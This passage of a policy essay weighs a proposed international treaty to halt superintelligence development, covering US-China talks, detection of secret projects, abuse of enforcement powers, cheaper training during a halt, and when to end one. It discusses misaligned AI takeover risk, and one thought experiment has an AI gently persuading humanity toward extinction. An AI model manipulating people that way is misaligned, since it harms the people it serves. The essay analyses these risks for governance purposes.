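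Evaluators inside a company might discover that a model was dangerous before its release. But accepting evaluators would be voluntary, and a careless developer can refuse. Amodei's third step would have to deal with that developer, and it is the step AI companies control least.

### Where the diplomacy stands

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but not to stop developing it. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that China calls the dialogue an "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean that the two governments share MIRI's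 worry. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the American position as of 10 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He said this would help prevent misunderstandings, but that they would continue to compete. Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, around a summit on 18 and 19 November.

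A warning channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, one of the ways mutual sabotage could lead to war. Shared testing methods would also help inspectors if there were ever a treaty. Scher and colleagues recommend starting with such confidence-building because arms control has usually developed in stages. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and the later stages can't begin without his agreement.

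In the United States, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It may make the six companies somewhat more careful, but it is voluntary, sets no limit on training and doesn't apply to anyone who hasn't signed.

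### Cheating

A country might sign a treaty and secretly continue developing AI. Large projects would be hard to conceal because they need many thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a large staff. MIRI's draft agreement relies on satellites, spies, purchase records and inspections to find the chips, and on interviews and resident auditors to monitor the researchers. Members would offer asylum to anyone who reported a violation.

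The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. If each person on a secret project independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of being exposed that year, and one with 20 people has an 18 per cent chance. Informers are therefore much better protection against an industrial effort than against a small group with a new idea.

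The draft treaty is weak when the suspected violator is one of its two leaders, the United States or China. A surprise inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would still gather its own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learned, and a veto would look very suspicious. But the other country could then only protest, leave the treaty, or attack a nuclear power. Between the two leaders, the treaty would therefore depend on the same mixture of spying and threats as MAIM, though with better information and clearer rules.

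Plan A is designed to make successful cheating less valuable. Research would be public, so that no company could hide a dangerous breakthrough. Each side's newest computers would be in places the other could reach, so a country that broke the deal would quickly lose its own. The AI Futures Project considers a hypothetical secret Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam, and argues that it would probably fail.

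The danger from a hidden project also depends on the size of the legal ones. Suppose a government hides 100,000 H100s. If a dangerous AI takes 10²⁷ operations to train, those chips could train it in under ten months. In a world that had dismantled its chip factories, the project might have no competitor. Under Plan A it would face legal projects with far more chips, so it would gain little military advantage. Those larger projects protect people from a hostile government that controls its AI. If the hidden AI is misaligned, they protect people only if the legal AIs are safe and able to contain it, so all the doubts about safe AI with a head start apply here too.

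Both designs still require officials to use judgement. If a shipment of chips goes missing, they will have to decide whether it is an accounting error or the beginning of a secret cluster. They may prefer the innocent explanation if the alternative is a confrontation that their government doesn't want.

### Refusal to join

Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow if the United States and China lead. Members would get security and supervised access to AI chips, and outsiders would face export controls and perhaps sanctions. This threat is credible even without military force because a few companies in a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips and can't easily sign treaties, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a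 similar arrangement for AI.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that this kind of pressure can limit the spread of a weapon without stopping it entirely. The treaty has 191 parties, and most countries that could have built a nuclear weapon have not. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. That is a good record for a weapon whose spread the world can survive, but an AI treaty with four such exceptions would have failed if any one of them built a misaligned superintelligence.

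The most serious problem is that the United States or China might refuse to join, because nobody could safely force either of them. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who understood the danger would want the treaty for their own countries' sake. This is plausible, since in the game with two developers, each prefers that both hold back when an attempt seems dangerous enough. But the reply doesn't explain how leaders would come to believe in the danger. A reader of *AI 2040* complains that it assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view by 2028, even though a typical presidential candidate would find the idea of superintelligence absurd.

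The same reader thinks a government that did accept the danger would probably take over the AI companies. A takeover would not necessarily prevent a treaty, and a single state-owned project might be easier to inspect than several private ones. But it would put the technology under officials who might be more interested in its military uses, which is the outcome Buterin fears.

### Abuse of the enforcement powers

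Permission to attack AI projects could become an excuse to attack a rival for other reasons. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Evidence about AI would often be more ambiguous, since an attacker might know only how many chips a project had and have to guess how it was using them.

The draft's safeguards would help onlookers recognise abuse. If a government said it was attacking a data centre and then bombed the presidential palace, everybody could see that it had broken the rules. But any member could attack before the Executive Council had considered the evidence, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The safeguards would therefore bind France or India much more tightly than the two countries with the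 most weapons.

The two leaders could also amend the treaty by themselves. Other members could recommend changes, but an amendment would need only the Council's agreement to take effect. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on the grounds that it can act quickly and that the treaty reflects where power already lies. They would allow more countries to join the Council later. A larger Council would be fairer, but it would also be more likely to do nothing if every member still had a veto.

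One remedy would be to require approval from several unaligned countries before any attack that wasn't urgent. But a government about to attack would call almost every case urgent. Detecting violations early would probably help more, because a coalition with a year to respond has time to listen to objections.

### How much coercion remains

A critic of pivotal acts observes that "do not build AGI" is a political rule, and that there are two ways to impose one. Most people can agree to it by treaty and enforce it on the few who refuse, or a few people can carry out a pivotal act, using overwhelming power to enforce it on everyone. Both use force on somebody, but the treaty has more consent behind it, and those who enforce it must obey it too.

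How much force the treaty needs depends mostly on which countries stay out. If they are small and have no chip factories, export controls may be enough, and the coercion would be similar to that in existing controls on nuclear material. If a country has its own chips but no nuclear weapons, the coalition might have to bomb it. Bombing Russia could start a nuclear war, so the coalition would have to win its consent by offering something valuable in return.

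Member states would also have to coerce their own people. A company or researcher who disagreed with the treaty would have to obey it or face fines or imprisonment. Governments already do this with nuclear secrets and many dangerous materials, and few people object. AI is different because millions of people have at least basic skills in it, and a ban on teaching or publishing certain methods would restrict ordinary speech.

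Consent may also weaken over time. The treaty has no end date, so people born long after it began would be bound by an agreement they had never accepted and could hardly leave. Most laws also bind people who never accepted them, but this treaty would allow a foreign government to bomb a country that withdrew.

### Cheaper training during a halt

A halt gives people more time, but the computing power needed for a dangerous AI may keep falling during the halt. Scher and colleagues warn that if research continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. The research ban is meant to make such monitoring unnecessary.

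The table shows how long a halt would last before a hidden group could train a dangerous AI in one year. It again assumes that this takes 10²⁷ operations today and that the group uses H100s at practical speed.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | With 1,000 hidden chips | With the 16 chips anyone may own |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2 years | 4 years |
| Threefold | 4 years | 8 years |
| 1.3-fold | 17 years | 32 years |
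| 1.1-fold | 46 years | 89 years |

If research continued at either of the faster rates, a halt would hold for less than a decade. A research ban that cut progress to a small fraction of its usual rate could make the halt last for decades, but not forever. Nobody knows how well a ban would work. It would remove most of the funding, large-cluster experiments and open discussion, but people could still think. The draft has no way to stop an idea that needs only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

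The technical body could lower its limits as training became cheaper, but each reduction would bring more people under supervision, including some ordinary computer owners. A halt that at first covered a few hundred data centres could eventually require officials to inspect universities and then homes.

### Time pressure and lasting tyranny

Even if nobody could cheat, people living under a halt might feel they had to hurry. Patients would want the cures a superintelligence might find, and companies would want profits. Officials might fear that the treaty was about to collapse. Scher and colleagues imagine leaders weighing the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves.

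In one thought experiment, an AI permanently stops every unauthorised project and ensures that designers achieve whatever goal they aim for, but people still have only a short time to choose that goal. One proposal, which seems fair, is to give everybody's wishes equal weight in a certain mathematical sense. An overlooked flaw leads the resulting AI to gently persuade people to have fewer children and shorter lives, until humanity dies out over a few dozen generations. The story is contrived, but it shows that removing competitors doesn't guarantee that people will take enough time to think.

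The opposite danger is that the halt lasts and becomes oppressive. An authority that tracks every large computing cluster, follows researchers from job to job and decides which ideas people may publish could use those powers against its critics. For this reason, Barnett and Scher don't rate the halt's risk of lasting tyranny as low.

Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse. If one company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The reply is serious, but it compares the treaty with only one alternative. Another is Plan A, under which the public could see the research, some of which would be secret under the treaty. The treaty's better protection is that two rival governments would have to cooperate, and neither would willingly let the other control its citizens. That protection would disappear if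 they ever became close allies.

### How a halt could end

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work on a superintelligence. Lifting the restrictions would also require strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and one cautious project that the whole world could monitor.

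The second condition is the hardest to satisfy. Nobody can fully test a method for aligning a superintelligence without building one, so the first attempt would still be what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. A halt also keeps researchers from training stronger models to test their methods on, though the technical body could allow exceptions. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but a halt could provide only the time.

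Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't attempt alignment until they have made themselves more intelligent, perhaps by copying human brains into computers. Soares adds that regulators would find it very hard to tell when AI had become safe, whereas brain copying has clearer criteria for success and much lower risks.

Critics reply that brain copying is many decades away and that breeding for intelligence would take several generations. A copied person running very fast would also have enormous power and could destroy humanity by accident. A supporter suggests copying many people with different values and increasing their abilities slowly, so that none could dominate the others. This would probably require a halt of fifty years or more, which makes sense only if the research ban keeps training from getting much cheaper.

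When to end a halt depends on how secure the halt is and how fast safety research advances. Suppose an immediate attempt to build a superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and research halves that chance at regular intervals. Each year of waiting also carries a small chance that a secret project succeeds first and kills everyone. The halt should then continue as long as another year of research would remove more risk than secret projects would add.

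| Yearly risk from secret projects | Time for research to halve the risk of an attempt | Best time to go ahead | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 years | After about 14 years | 19% |
| 1% | 20 years | After about 23 years | 38% |
| 5% | 5 years | After about 5 years | 42% |
| 5% | 20 years | Immediately | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about the danger may want halts of very different lengths. A leaky halt is worth little unless safety research is fast, while a secure one is valuable even if research is slow. MIRI's proposal depends on making the halt secure. The table leaves out the option of never building a superintelligence, which would be best if the halt became more secure with time and people could accept living without one.

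Rivals would still face limits on what they could build after the halt ended. The conditions for ending it include controls on the spread of dangerous AI, because even if the monitored project succeeded, a careless developer could build a misaligned superintelligence the following year.
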